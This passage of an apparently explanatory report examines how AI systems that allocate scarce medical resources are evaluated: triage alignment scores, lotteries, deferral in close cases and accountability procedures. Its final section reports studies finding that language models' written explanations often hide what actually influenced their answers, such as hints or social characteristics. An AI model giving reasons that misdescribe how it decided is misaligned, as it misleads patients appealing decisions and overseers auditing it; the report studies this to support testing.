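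These errors occur in practice. Chen and colleagues revised the triage dataset partly because of "frequent alignment errors" in the original. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that fixed expert scores can introduce bias, and partly for that reason they switched to learning the scores from people's answers. This reduces the influence of a few experts, but an attribute's meaning then depends on who was in the larger group, and researchers still wrote the questions.

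The objection is weaker than it looks, because the labels describe which attributes a choice expresses, and people can often agree on that even when they disagree about which choice is right. Someone who would treat the critical casualty first can still accept that treating two others instead shows more concern for the number of lives saved. Labels are most reliable for attributes like this one, which involve counting.

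They are least reliable for attributes such as fairness. Hu and colleagues define fairness as ignoring people's past actions, and moral desert as rewarding good actions and punishing bad ones. When the casualties differ in how they behaved, an answer high in moral desert is therefore low in fairness, and no choice can satisfy an operator who asks for high levels of both. Many people who think good conduct should count would also call rewarding it fair, so they would reject the "low fairness" label.

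To test the labels before using them, an evaluator can ask people who did not write the scenarios to read the definitions and label the answers independently, then drop cases on which they disagree. DARPA's call suggests checking the score itself with a person or simple program that follows a script. If a script that always saves the larger group does not get a high score for lives saved, the score is faulty.

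### Trust and correctness

DARPA's In the Moment programme treats trust as the sign that an alignment score is working. DARPA still describes the programme's central question as whether alignment affects people's willingness to delegate. This matters because a triage system that medics refuse to use won't help anyone, but trust can rise without any improvement in the decisions.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. Participants made choices in four triage scenarios, then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the choices matched, while leaving out the decision-maker's explanation made no statistically significant difference. Participants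 lacked the expertise to judge a triage decision, so they trusted the decision-maker more when it chose as they had. Experts have better grounds for their choices, but the same mechanism would lead a medic who underestimates chest pain in women to trust a system with the same fault.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains why trusting a system differs from judging its decisions. A walker at a fork in a trail faces a first-order decision about which path to take and a second-order decision about whose advice to follow. Trust concerns the second-order decision. A medic's willingness to delegate to a system reflects a view of it as a delegate, but doesn't establish that it treated the right casualty first.

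*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows mathematically that it can be better to delegate to a capable system with somewhat different values than to a perfectly aligned but less capable one. Suppose one system shares a medic's priorities completely but misjudges the injuries in 20 of 100 cases. Another departs from those priorities in 5 cases and misjudges the injuries in 5. By the medic's standards, the second system goes wrong in at most 10 cases. A fidelity test that states the prognosis in every case would still favour the first system, because it doesn't test whether either can assess an injury.

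### Faithful to an attribute it should not use

A system can follow an attribute perfectly even if nobody should use that attribute. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. Without a target attribute, the model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set the target to high moral desert, it chose the other person and cited their greater "moral merit", and the fidelity test counts that answer as a success.

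In war, that answer could be unlawful. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, allows priority in the order of treatment only for urgent medical reasons. It also prohibits adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria. Merit focus and affiliation focus, two of the four attributes in the later American study, conflict with this rule because neither responsibility for an attack nor membership of the medic's own unit is a medical reason to treat someone later or sooner.

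The programme's researchers could reply that measuring a tendency doesn't endorse it. Real medics may favour their own unit, and an army that wants to prevent this must first detect it. That is a good reason to measure affiliation focus, but it doesn't justify building the tendency into a system. McVay and colleagues set systems to combinations of attributes taken from actual participants, so a medic who favours comrades gets a system that does the same, and the medic's higher trust then counts in the system's favour.

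The wording of Article 12 leaves no room for unit membership as a reason for priority, even between patients with equal medical claims. This weakens another possible defence of these attributes, that they matter only in such ties. Dstl describes affiliation focus this way, as a choice between patients with comparable injuries. Medics can break the tie by lot or treat whoever is nearest. The written question also specifies that the injuries are comparable, whereas in practice medics have to judge this, and someone inclined to favour a comrade may be too quick to decide that they are.

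Saving the most lives is easier to defend under the convention because a patient's chance of survival is a medical matter, although passing over the most badly injured fits less well with the word "urgent". Prioritizing quality of life is harder to defend. Cohn and colleagues give being able to return to duty as one example of good recovery, which could allow a military reason to be treated as a medical one. They also warn that a strong preference for quality of life could give severely disabled patients lower priority. They conclude that personal profiles should complement official doctrine without overriding it.

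An operator must therefore decide which attributes are acceptable before anyone measures fidelity to them, as *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also notes. For a military system, the operator should start with the considerations the law excludes. A swap test can then check that casualties' units and their responsibility for the attack have no influence, by changing only one of these at a time. The test should include systems tuned to individual medics, because a commander's habits may carry over through a profile that never mentions units.

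## Testing how a system handles close cases

Even a hospital that publishes exact weights will face cases those weights barely settle. If a year of waiting counts as much as two years of life gained, A and B both score 17, and a small error in either prognosis would put one of them ahead. A system can respond to a close case by choosing anyway, by randomising, or by deferring to a human or another process. The evaluator has to know which response the operator wants before judging what the system does.

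### When each response is appropriate

Choosing in a close case makes sense when delay would do more harm than a slightly worse choice. For example, a donor kidney deteriorates while people debate, and a medic with two bleeding casualties has no time to consult anyone. Choosing also makes sense when the operator has decided in advance that even a one-point lead is enough to decide the case.

Randomising suits cases in which the claims are equal, or differ by less than the likely error in the estimates, and nobody can get better information in time. Separate software should make the draw, because a language model told to pick at random may favour the patient listed first. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which language models failed to randomise properly in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

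Deferring requires someone who is better placed to decide and has time to do so. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best deferral rule hands over the cases that the human is likely to handle better, rather than those where the model is least certain. If the doctor would also be guessing, deferral only adds delay. A system that is missing one fact, such as the date B started dialysis, can ask for it instead of deferring.

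Language models rarely take an offered coin toss, as the kidney experiments showed. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the stated preferences did not settle a question, models made assumptions to fill the gap, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Offering an "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not in others. A hospital using such a model could therefore rank tied patients by surname even though no one chose that rule.

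### Why people decline to choose

Researchers often assume that people who choose to toss a coin consider the two options equally good. McElfresh and colleagues tested that assumption in *Indecision Modeling*. In a pilot study, they showed 15 pairs of potential kidney recipients to 62 people who could choose a patient or toss a coin, and to 60 who had to choose a patient. If a toss meant "equally good", counting it as half a vote for each patient should have reproduced the second group's choices.

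| Group and method of counting | Share of votes for the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| Had to choose | 16.6% |
| Could toss a coin, tosses ignored | 11.3% |
| Could toss a coin, tosses split in half | 22.7% |

Neither way of counting matched. On one pair, 35 of the 62 people who could toss a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. Forcing a choice made a preference look like near-consensus, even though most people would rather not act on it.

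The researchers then turned several possible reasons for tossing a coin into mathematical models. Each model gives both patients a score and compares the scores with a personal threshold. The table applies the models to three invented pairs of scores, with a threshold of 2 for "too similar" and 10 for the other score-based reasons. The last column shows how many people each model fitted best in the main study. In that study, 106 of the 132 people tossed a coin at least once.

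| Reason for tossing a coin | 17 against 16 | 25 against 12 | 4 against 3 | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | Toss | Choose | Toss | 29 people |
| Both are deserving | Toss | Toss | Choose | 22 |
| Neither is deserving | Choose | Choose | Toss | 8 |
| The patients are too different | Choose | Toss | Choose | 11 |
| Neither patient is better on every attribute | Depends | Depends | Depends | 0 |

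No single model explains why people decline to choose. Among these reasons, "too similar" was the best fit for the most people, but only for 27%. A neural network, which gives no reason, fitted best for another 30%, although for the typical person it predicted new answers worse than guessing did. "Both are deserving" came slightly ahead when models were measured by the probability they gave to the answers in the test set. For the typical person, that probability was about 44%, compared with 43% for "too similar" and 33% for guessing.

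An evaluator who gives the system the option of a coin toss should therefore include pairs with the same gap at high and low scores, as in the first and third columns, and ask the system to explain its choice. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people toss a coin to avoid a difficult decision or responsibility for it. That is understandable in a survey participant, but a hospital has no reason to want its software to avoid decisions in this way.

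### The case for lotteries and the case against

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek defended lotteries even when one option would save more people. He imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six people a 50% chance of being saved. He argued that each death is a loss to the person who dies, and that nobody suffers the five losses added together.

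John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) argues that people who need a good have claims to it, and that fairness requires satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. A hospital can't divide a kidney between two patients, but it can give each of them a chance of getting it. Fairness then calls for equal chances if their claims are equal, and can call for a weighted lottery if they aren't. Broome accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh fairness.

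The main objection to deciding by chance is that it saves fewer lives on average. Flipping a coin between one person and a group of five, as Taurek proposes, saves three people on average, while giving the drug to the group saves five. Weighting the draw by group size gives the five a 5/6 chance and saves about 4.3. The objection is much weaker in a close case. When two patients would gain almost the same from a kidney, choosing between them by chance barely reduces the total benefit.

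A lottery depends on a judgement about which differences are too small to matter. Suppose a hospital draws lots whenever the expected gains are within two years of each other, and three patients would gain 15, 13.5 and 12 years. The first and second are tied, and so are the second and third, but the first has priority over the third, so the hospital has to decide in advance who enters the draw. A lottery also gives the loser no reason for losing, as critics point out, but inventing a reason would be worse when none favours either patient.

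### Pennsylvania's weighted lotteries

Lotteries are rare in health care. *Lottery or Triage?* cites Oregon, which used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2020, Pennsylvania hospitals drew lots for remdesivir, a scarce antiviral drug for Covid-19.

A model hospital policy from the University of Pittsburgh (2020) put medical benefit first. If evidence showed that some clinical group benefited more from a drug, that group had priority, and hospitals needed a lottery or a reserve system only if they couldn't treat everyone eligible. Slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2024) list the weights for remdesivir in May 2020:

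| Patient | Change in chance | With a baseline of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Essential worker | +25% | 31.25% |
| Lives in a highly disadvantaged area | +25% | 31.25% |
| More than 50% likely to die within a year from an underlying condition | −50% | 12.5% |

A June update raised the odds for pregnant patients. According to slides published by the National Academies, the baseline was the number of courses of treatment divided by the projected number of patients, so 20 courses for 80 patients would give 25%. Weighting the odds can push the expected number of courses above the supply. If 32 of the 80 patients qualified for one increase and 8 for the reduction, the hospital would expect to give 10 courses to the first group, 1 to the second and 10 to the other 40 patients, for a total of 21. It would have to lower the baseline to 23.8% to bring the expected total down to 20.

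The Pennsylvania Department of Health defended the extra weight for disadvantaged areas by saying that redressing inequities is a core goal of public health. McCaughey (2020), in *Using Lifesaving Drugs as a Means of Redistribution*, objected that ethicists had traditionally recommended either treating whoever would benefit most or giving everyone an equal chance. She also wrote that middle-class patients were "toast", but in the example above, a patient with no adjustment has a 23.8% chance, compared with 25% in an equal lottery. The small size of the weight doesn't settle her objection to counting neighbourhood at all, which is a disagreement about values.

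RT Magazine reported on research that found the lottery made the distribution of remdesivir more equitable. But a fair lottery doesn't help patients who never enter it. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes a later Pennsylvania lottery that used health records to look for everyone eligible, instead of waiting for them to seek treatment, and provided transport for people without a car.

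An evaluator can check a lottery's weights against real outcomes, but this is slow. Telling a 31.25% chance from a 25% chance takes about 810 patients in each group, by the same standards as the earlier sample-size calculation. Running the software thousands of times on simulated patients is quicker. The evaluator should also check the logs for repeated draws, because staff who can redraw until they like the result can choose who is selected.

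### Refusing to ration by blame

Drawing lots can also be a way of refusing to count a difference between patients. In the former smoker's case, Hosseini and colleagues found that most people gave the kidney to patient A, who had never smoked, while the 19 model configurations drew lots in 82.6% of their answers. Yet models rated patients like B, the former smoker, almost as responsible for their behaviour as people did. The researchers call this the judgement–consequence gap.

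The near-identical ratings come from a different scenario, in which A had already received the kidney because of B's behaviour and B had sometimes continued it. When the models also had to make the choice, they blamed B less than people did on average, partly because they made far more allowance for patients who could not have known the risk:

| | People, all cases | Models, B knew the risk | Models, B could not easily have known |
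|---|---|---|---|
| B responsible for the behaviour (out of 7) | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B responsible for the kidney failure (out of 7) | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| B's own fault for missing the kidney (out of 7) | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Chose A | 67.6% | 24.2% | 7.5% |

Part of the overall gap therefore comes from the models' milder judgements of B, so the real gap is smaller than the overall comparison suggests. But a gap remains, because when B knew the risk, the models held B about as responsible as people did for the behaviour and the illness, and still chose A in only 24.2% of answers.

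Someone can consistently hold B responsible for smoking and think the hospital should ignore it. Deciding against B because of that responsibility requires a further premise, that bad choices should lower a person's priority for treatment. The models rated such decisions unfair, which conflicts with that premise. Surgeons reason in the same way when they treat a badly injured drunk driver before a victim with lighter wounds.

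The models' written explanations support the same conclusion. Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 further answers with explanations from five model configurations. In 279 of them, the model rated B highly responsible but still drew lots, and 97% of those explanations both acknowledged B's responsibility and appealed to fairness. This is only supporting evidence, because a simple keyword program sorted the explanations and an explanation may not reveal what produced the answer. Turning on reasoning also raised the share of random draws from 81.5% to 88.0%, even though it made most models attribute more responsibility to B for the illness.

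Other results fit less well with a principled refusal. If blame should never affect who gets a kidney, it shouldn't matter whether B knew the risk, but the share choosing A fell by two-thirds when B could not easily have known. Some configurations evidently ration by blame some of the time. Random draws also fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, and choices of both A and B rose.

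Most configurations drew lots almost every time, which is still better described as a principled refusal to count blame. To distinguish this from reluctance to choose, the test could add one case where B would gain ten more years from the kidney than A, and another where the advantage is reversed. A system that only refuses to count blame should pick whoever would gain more, while one that keeps drawing lots in both cases is avoiding the decision.

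The closest evidence comes from a version about hip replacement, in which smoking raises the risk of surgical complications. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, which had always drawn lots for kidneys, gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. Across all configurations, however, the share choosing the non-smoker was only 23%, compared with 16% for kidneys, a difference that was not statistically significant.

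### Deferring when a prediction is uncertain

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a deferral rule for hard-to-place kidneys. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient, often because hospital after hospital declined them while they deteriorated. The organisations that place organs can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but this passes over patients higher on the list.

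The system estimates the probability *p* that someone in the first 100 places on the list will accept the kidney. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence carries a penalty of 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Sending an easily placed kidney out of sequence carries a penalty of *β*, because it bypasses patients unfairly. The kidney should stay in sequence when *p* is at least 1/(1 + *β*), according to the threshold formula used for emergency referrals. Pollack and colleagues set *β* at 0.5, which makes the threshold two-thirds.

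Two simple models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules, each give a 99% confidence interval for *p*. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds:

- An interval of 91.8% to 93.9% keeps the kidney in sequence.
- An interval of 3.2% to 6.7% sends it out of sequence.
- An interval of 48.6% to 71.0% includes the threshold, so the model abstains.

The system acts if both models recommend the same action, or if one recommends an action and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they disagree. On 21,574 test kidneys, it acted in 93.5% of cases and deferred in 6.5%.

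Pollack and colleagues had no human reviewers, so a more complex model, XGBoost, decided the deferred cases. It correctly predicted early acceptance for 70.4% of them. The system did worse on the kidneys for which only one simple model made a recommendation, with an accuracy of 56.5% or 60.6% depending on the model. It was therefore deciding some of its hardest cases and deferring easier ones. Deferring the single-model cases too would have raised the deferred share to 20.6% and cut the average cost per kidney from 0.143 to 0.135.

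The intervals also describe groups of similar kidneys, not individual ones. If 70% of the kidneys in a large group were accepted early, about 1,350 past examples would be enough for the whole interval to lie above two-thirds. The system would then act confidently on every kidney in the group, although three in ten would be hard to place. With enough data, it would almost never defer, however close the cases were.

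Because the models learned from past decisions, the researchers also checked what the models had learned by asking an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare 113 rules with the medical literature. The agent endorsed 62, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reversing eight. Six of those eight rules sent kidneys out of sequence largely because of high creatinine, which can indicate a sudden injury to the donor's kidneys. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys do not necessarily fail sooner after transplant.

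This is a useful way to look for outdated habits, but the result is preliminary. The agent chose the papers and devised its own criteria, and the researchers had told it to prioritize creatinine rules. A reversal could also backfire, because evidence that a kidney is good doesn't show that hospitals will accept it. A good kidney that hospitals keep declining may go to waste if it stays in sequence.

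Deferral can also affect groups of patients differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that predictions are often least certain for under-represented groups, so a system that defers uncertain cases leaves more of the decisions about those groups to unaided humans and can widen existing disparities. An evaluator should compare how often each group is deferred and what happens to the deferred patients in each.

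### Deferring when values are contested

The kidney system defers when it can't tell which side of the threshold a kidney falls on. It never defers because people disagree about where the threshold should be. The researchers chose *β* = 0.5 themselves, which makes wasting a kidney twice as bad as bypassing the list unnecessarily. Someone who cares more about the order of the list would choose a higher value, and the same evidence could then lead to a different action:

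| 99% interval for *p* | *β* = 0.5 (threshold 66.7%) | *β* = 1 (threshold 50%) | *β* = 2 (threshold 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.8–93.9% | Keep in sequence | Keep in sequence | Keep in sequence |
| 49.9–66.3% | Send out | Abstain | Keep in sequence |
| 3.2–6.7% | Send out | Send out | Send out |

The middle row is one of the decision tree's actual rules. It gives a settled answer at *β* = 0.5, although a person who preferred *β* = 2 would choose the opposite.

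To test whether a system recognises this kind of close case, an evaluator needs cases with no uncertainty about the medical facts and a range of weights that the reference group is prepared to defend. Suppose the members of a hospital committee would credit a year of waiting with anything from one to four years of life gained. A has waited one year and would gain 15 years from the kidney, and B would gain 5. Lengthening B's wait moves the pair into the disputed range and out again:

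| B's wait | Credit at which A and B tie | Committee | Response to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | All favour A | Choose A |
| 6 years | 2 | Divided | Defer |
| 12 years | 0.9 | All favour B | Choose B |

A simple score is the deferral rate on divided cases minus the rate on agreed ones. A system that defers on 90% of divided cases and 10% of agreed ones scores 80 points, while a system that always or never defers scores zero. The evaluator can then make the prognosis uncertain in some of the agreed cases and ask the system what would help it decide. The answer might be another scan if the prognosis is uncertain, but for B's six-year wait it should be a decision about how much waiting counts, since a scan can't determine that.

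The operator also has to decide who receives these cases. A rule that passes on the cases a human would handle better works for predictions, because researchers can compare the human's accuracy with the system's. They can't make that comparison when the question is how much credit a year of waiting deserves, so the recipient needs the authority to settle that question more than medical expertise. If the system passes B's case to whichever doctor is on duty, one who counts each year of waiting as one year of life will choose A, and a colleague on the next shift who counts it as three will choose B.

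## Judging the procedure and the reasons given

Whoever decides how much a year of waiting counts will disappoint someone. If a hospital committee counts each year of waiting as equal to one year of life, patient A gets the kidney, and nobody can prove to patient B that this weight is right. The committee can still show B how it chose the weight. This is a procedural justification, which defends a decision by how it was reached. An evaluator can check such a justification even when the weights themselves are a matter of opinion.

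### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known account of a fair procedure comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who developed it for health services and insurers that must refuse to pay for some treatments. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) describes how some countries first set up national commissions to write principles for rationing. The principles proved too general and unclear to use, and reasonable people also disagree about them, for instance about how much extra priority the worst off should have. Daniels thinks people can agree more easily on a fair process.

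Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update under the same title, list four conditions. *Publicity* means people can find out the grounds for a decision. *Relevance* means the decision rests on reasons that stakeholders can agree are relevant. *Revision and appeal* means people can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it. *Enforcement* means someone makes sure the other three conditions hold.

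A person can accept a reason as relevant without accepting the result. For example, A can agree that B's six-year wait matters and still think it matters less than ten extra years of life.

Daniels expects a health service to work out its reasons over time as it faces real cases, rather than fix all its principles in advance. That is awkward for software, which needs its weights set before the first patient arrives. An operator can approximate Daniels's process by dating each version of the weights and recording which case or argument led to each change.

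Researchers have already turned the four conditions into an audit tool for English health commissioners, described in the protocol *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* For an AI system that allocates kidneys or ventilators, an auditor could ask the following:

| Condition | Question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Can B find out which rules and weights put A first? | Dated, published rules that let an outsider recompute the ranking |
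| Relevance | Would patients and doctors accept every factor that moves the choice? | Swap tests, plus a review of the factors by people outside the project |
| Revision and appeal | Has a challenge ever changed a decision or a rule, and how long did it take? | A log of appeals with dates and outcomes |
| Enforcement | Who checks all this, and can they stop the system? | A named body, its audit reports and a case in which it intervened |

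A scoring formula published on one sheet of paper can satisfy the publicity condition, but publishing a language model's instructions isn't enough because they don't reveal how the model will weigh waiting against years of life. The operator would also have to publish the model version, the settings and test results such as the cost ratio recovered from the model's choices, and keep old versions available. Yamin and colleagues couldn't rerun the version of ChatGPT Health that had missed the asthma cases, and a patient appealing against a choice made by a withdrawn model would have the same problem.

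A list of inputs doesn't show whether a language model used only relevant factors either, since a model can infer income from a postcode. The table therefore covers factors that affect the choice.

### How Americans set the points for kidneys

The US kidney reform is an example of a public process for choosing weights. The planned system, called continuous distribution, would replace hard boundaries between groups of patients with one composite score. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports on a survey that OPTN ran in early 2022 to help decide how much each part of the score should count.

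The survey used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns pairwise comparisons into weights. Participants saw two patient profiles at a time, such as someone with no remaining way to get dialysis and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years. They said which should have more priority and by how much, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The eight attributes formed 28 possible pairs.

Suppose a participant rates urgency 3 times as important as waiting, and waiting 2 times as important as living near the donor hospital. If they also rate urgency 6 times as important as nearness, the answers fit together exactly, and the weights are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. People are rarely so tidy. If the participant says 9 instead of 6, no set of weights fits all three answers. A standard remedy is to take the geometric mean of each attribute's ratings, which here gives:

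- urgency: (1 × 3 × 9)^(1/3) = 3.00
- waiting: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.87
- nearness: (1/9 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.38

Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 71%, 21% and 9% (rounded).

Among the 431 participants, urgency came first and placing kidneys efficiently came last. But 65% of them were transplant hospital professionals and only 10% were patients. Larkin acknowledges that the overall result leans towards the professionals, and gives a second version that counts all six groups equally. That version overweights small groups. The "general public/other" group made up 1% of participants, or about four people, so each of them counted as much as dozens of hospital staff. Larkin warns the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

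The wording also mattered. Four days after the survey opened, OPTN clarified that the alternative to "a very nearby candidate" was someone a very long flight away. Such extreme profiles also make the weights hard to apply to ordinary patients. Someone who ranks a patient without dialysis far above one who has waited 12 years has said little about how to compare 4 years of waiting with 6.

The survey was meant to inform the kidney committee, which would also consider its own priorities, the written comments and the requirements of federal law. Simulation then showed the effects each set of weights would have. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes software that cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Committee members could explore the results of thousands of possible policies on an interactive website.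 This helps with relevance as well as speed, because a member who favors a weight can see who would lose under it.

This work stopped before it produced a new policy. In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, ordered a pause on all new continuous distribution work until OPTN had dealt with organs offered out of sequence. One member of the kidney committee was disappointed and thought both jobs could go on together, according to the committee's minutes (OPTN, 2025). A month later, HRSA told patient representatives that the pause didn't rule out the new system, but that known problems had to be solved and funding found first (OPTN, 2025). In a memo that same month, HRSA said it expected work to resume as resources allowed (HRSA, 2025). By March 2026 the group working on out-of-sequence offers was moving from assessment to planning,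 with recommendations due in April (OPTN, 2026). The older kidney rules stay in place in the meantime.

### A change of weights before public comment

Lungs have had a composite score since March 2023, and a recent change to it tests the same procedure under pressure. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after:

| Part of the score | Before | After |
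|---|---|---|
| Survival while waiting | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being hard to match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being a child or a past living donor | 25% | 23.6% |
| Efficient placement | 10% | 15% |

Raising the weight of efficiency from 10 points to 15 out of 100 can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose patient X has 50 of the 90 points unrelated to efficiency and 2 of the 10 efficiency points, while patient Y has 46 and 5. X leads by 52 to 51. After the change, if each patient keeps the same share of every part, Y leads by 50.9 to 50.2.

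OPTN's board approved the change as an emergency action on 20 November 2025, after a directive from HRSA, whose preliminary analysis had linked the 2023 score to a rise in out-of-sequence offers. The rules required public comment within six months, according to OPTN (2026), but the new weights were already in force by the time people commented. In comments posted in July 2026, respondents objected that the specialist lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients on the list. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked why the board appeared to have overridden unanimous expert advice.

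An auditor using the four conditions would reach a mixed finding. The aim of the change is public, as are the weights, to four decimal places. The reasons for departing from the committee's advice are harder to find. LifeLink of Georgia, an organ recovery organisation, accepted in its comment that the board had the authority to decide, but asked it to acknowledge the committee's recommendation and explain why it had not followed it. Comments can still lead to a reversal, but too late for patients who lose an offer in the meantime. In June 2026 a board member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence offers by organ, which would help people judge whether the change had worked, but staff were still developing them (OPTN, 2026).

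### The UK liver score and younger patients

A procedure can also go wrong gradually, without anyone overriding anyone else. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, began using a Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers nationally. For each available liver, the score estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with it and without it, then ranks patients by the difference.

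The five-year limit sounds technical, but it determines whose benefit counts. Take two invented patients and, for simplicity, suppose their survival is certain:

| | Years with transplant | Years without | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 30 | 2 | 28 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Patient aged 65 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The younger patient would gain four times as much life but still ranks second. Most recipients now survive for five years, so the years the score counts with a transplant differ little between patients, and the score depends mainly on how soon each patient is likely to die without one. Older patients tend to be at greater risk of dying soon without a transplant.

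The pattern became widely known in November 2023, more than five years after the scheme began, when the *Financial Times* published Madhumita Murgia's investigation, which followed a woman in her early thirties waiting for a liver. Attia and colleagues (2024) then found, in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, that the score disadvantaged younger patients.

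Each rejected patient could in principle learn their own score, but finding an age pattern requires someone to be responsible for checking and to publish scores and offers by age group regularly. Extending the horizon would also be complicated, because estimates of survival 15 years after a transplant have to come from people who had their operations at least 15 years ago, when treatment was different. A committee could reasonably prefer five years for that reason, but it should defend the choice in public and say which patients it disadvantages.

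### Disability complaints about ventilator plans

In the spring of 2020, American disability groups challenged state plans for rationing ventilators before hospitals had to use them. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. Advocates complained in March to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services. About two weeks later, the office announced that Alabama had withdrawn the plan. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines the same month, removing criteria that gave people lower priority because of particular disabilities, and Tennessee followed in June.

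The complaints worked quickly partly because the plans were public. Advocates could point to a sentence in a plan and a federal law it appeared to break. If the same preference had been hidden in a language model, they would have needed test cases to find it.

Scoring also disadvantaged some disabled patients in ways that were harder to see than an exclusion. The SOFA score measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 5 points for speech and only 1 for none. A fully alert patient who has never been able to speak therefore scores 11 out of 15, which SOFA counts as 2 points of organ failure. If the rest of the patient's SOFA score is 4, those 2 points raise it to 6, enough to lose first priority under Pennsylvania's cutoff. Tennessee's revision let staff adjust the score for patients with underlying disabilities.

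An evaluator can test for this with a case that describes two alert patients with equal prospects, one of whom has a lifelong speech disability, and gives the raw coma score. A system that ranks the patient with the disability lower has followed the published formula but misjudged that patient's condition.

### Testing the reasons a system gives

Publicity and appeal both depend on the stated reasons being the real ones. Suppose a system chooses A over B because A is younger, but its stated reason is that A will gain more years of life. B might spend weeks collecting evidence about prognosis, all of it irrelevant to how the decision was made.

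When a scoring formula ranks patients, the calculation is also the explanation, so there is little risk that the explanation misdescribes how the ranking was made. The same is true of the written rules that Pollack and colleagues use to route kidneys, which take the form "if the donor's creatinine is below this level and the KDPI below that one". A language model produces both its choice and its explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how the model made the choice.

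The basic test is to change the factor the system cites. If the system says it chose B because of the six-year wait, the evaluator cuts the wait to one year, the same as A's, and asks again. The effect of waiting time is

share of runs choosing B with the long wait − share choosing B with the short one

Suppose the system picks B in 36 of 40 runs with the long wait and in 34 of 40 with the short one. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so the runs show no sign that waiting time mattered. If removing B's two children from the case description then cuts B's share of runs from 90% to 30%, the children explain the choice better than the reason the system gave.

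| | Changing the factor changes the choice | Changing it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **System cites the factor** | The reason is supported | The reason is doubtful |
| **System doesn't cite it** | A hidden influence | Nothing to explain |

A true reason can fail the test if the change is too small. Under the formula from the kidney example with *k* = 4, A scores 19 and B scores 29. Cutting B's wait from six years to four lowers B's score to 21, so B still wins, even though waiting time was the whole reason for B's lead. With a wait of one year, B scores 9 and loses. A true reason can also fail if another reason would have been enough by itself. If B has waited longer and would also gain more years, removing the wait still leaves B ahead. The evaluator should therefore test each cited reason in many pairs where the other considerations favour A.

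Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) ran a more elaborate version of this test in *Walk the Talk?* They changed the concepts in a question one at a time, measured how much each change affected a model's answers, and compared these effects with the concepts the model cited in its explanations. Some explanations concealed the influence of social characteristics. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers.

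In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but the biased giraffe estimates in the 2026 study by Betley and colleagues showed that the problem persists.

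These studies used exam questions and factual estimates more than allocation choices, and research on moral choices has largely passed over the issue. In their 2026 survey of 69 papers, Snoswell and colleagues also counted what each paper measured:

| What the papers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer | 52 (75%) |
| Asked the model to justify its verdict | 33 (48%) |
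| Rated the quality of the reasoning | 27 (39%) |
| Checked whether the verdict was within reasonable bounds | 10 (15%) |
| Tested whether the justification really grounded the verdict | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification has value only if the system would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases. If the system gives B the kidney because "six years is too long to wait", it should also give weight to a six-year wait when the patient is someone else. An evaluator can test this by collecting the reasons from one set of cases, writing new pairs to which they also apply, and counting how often the system's choices follow those reasons.

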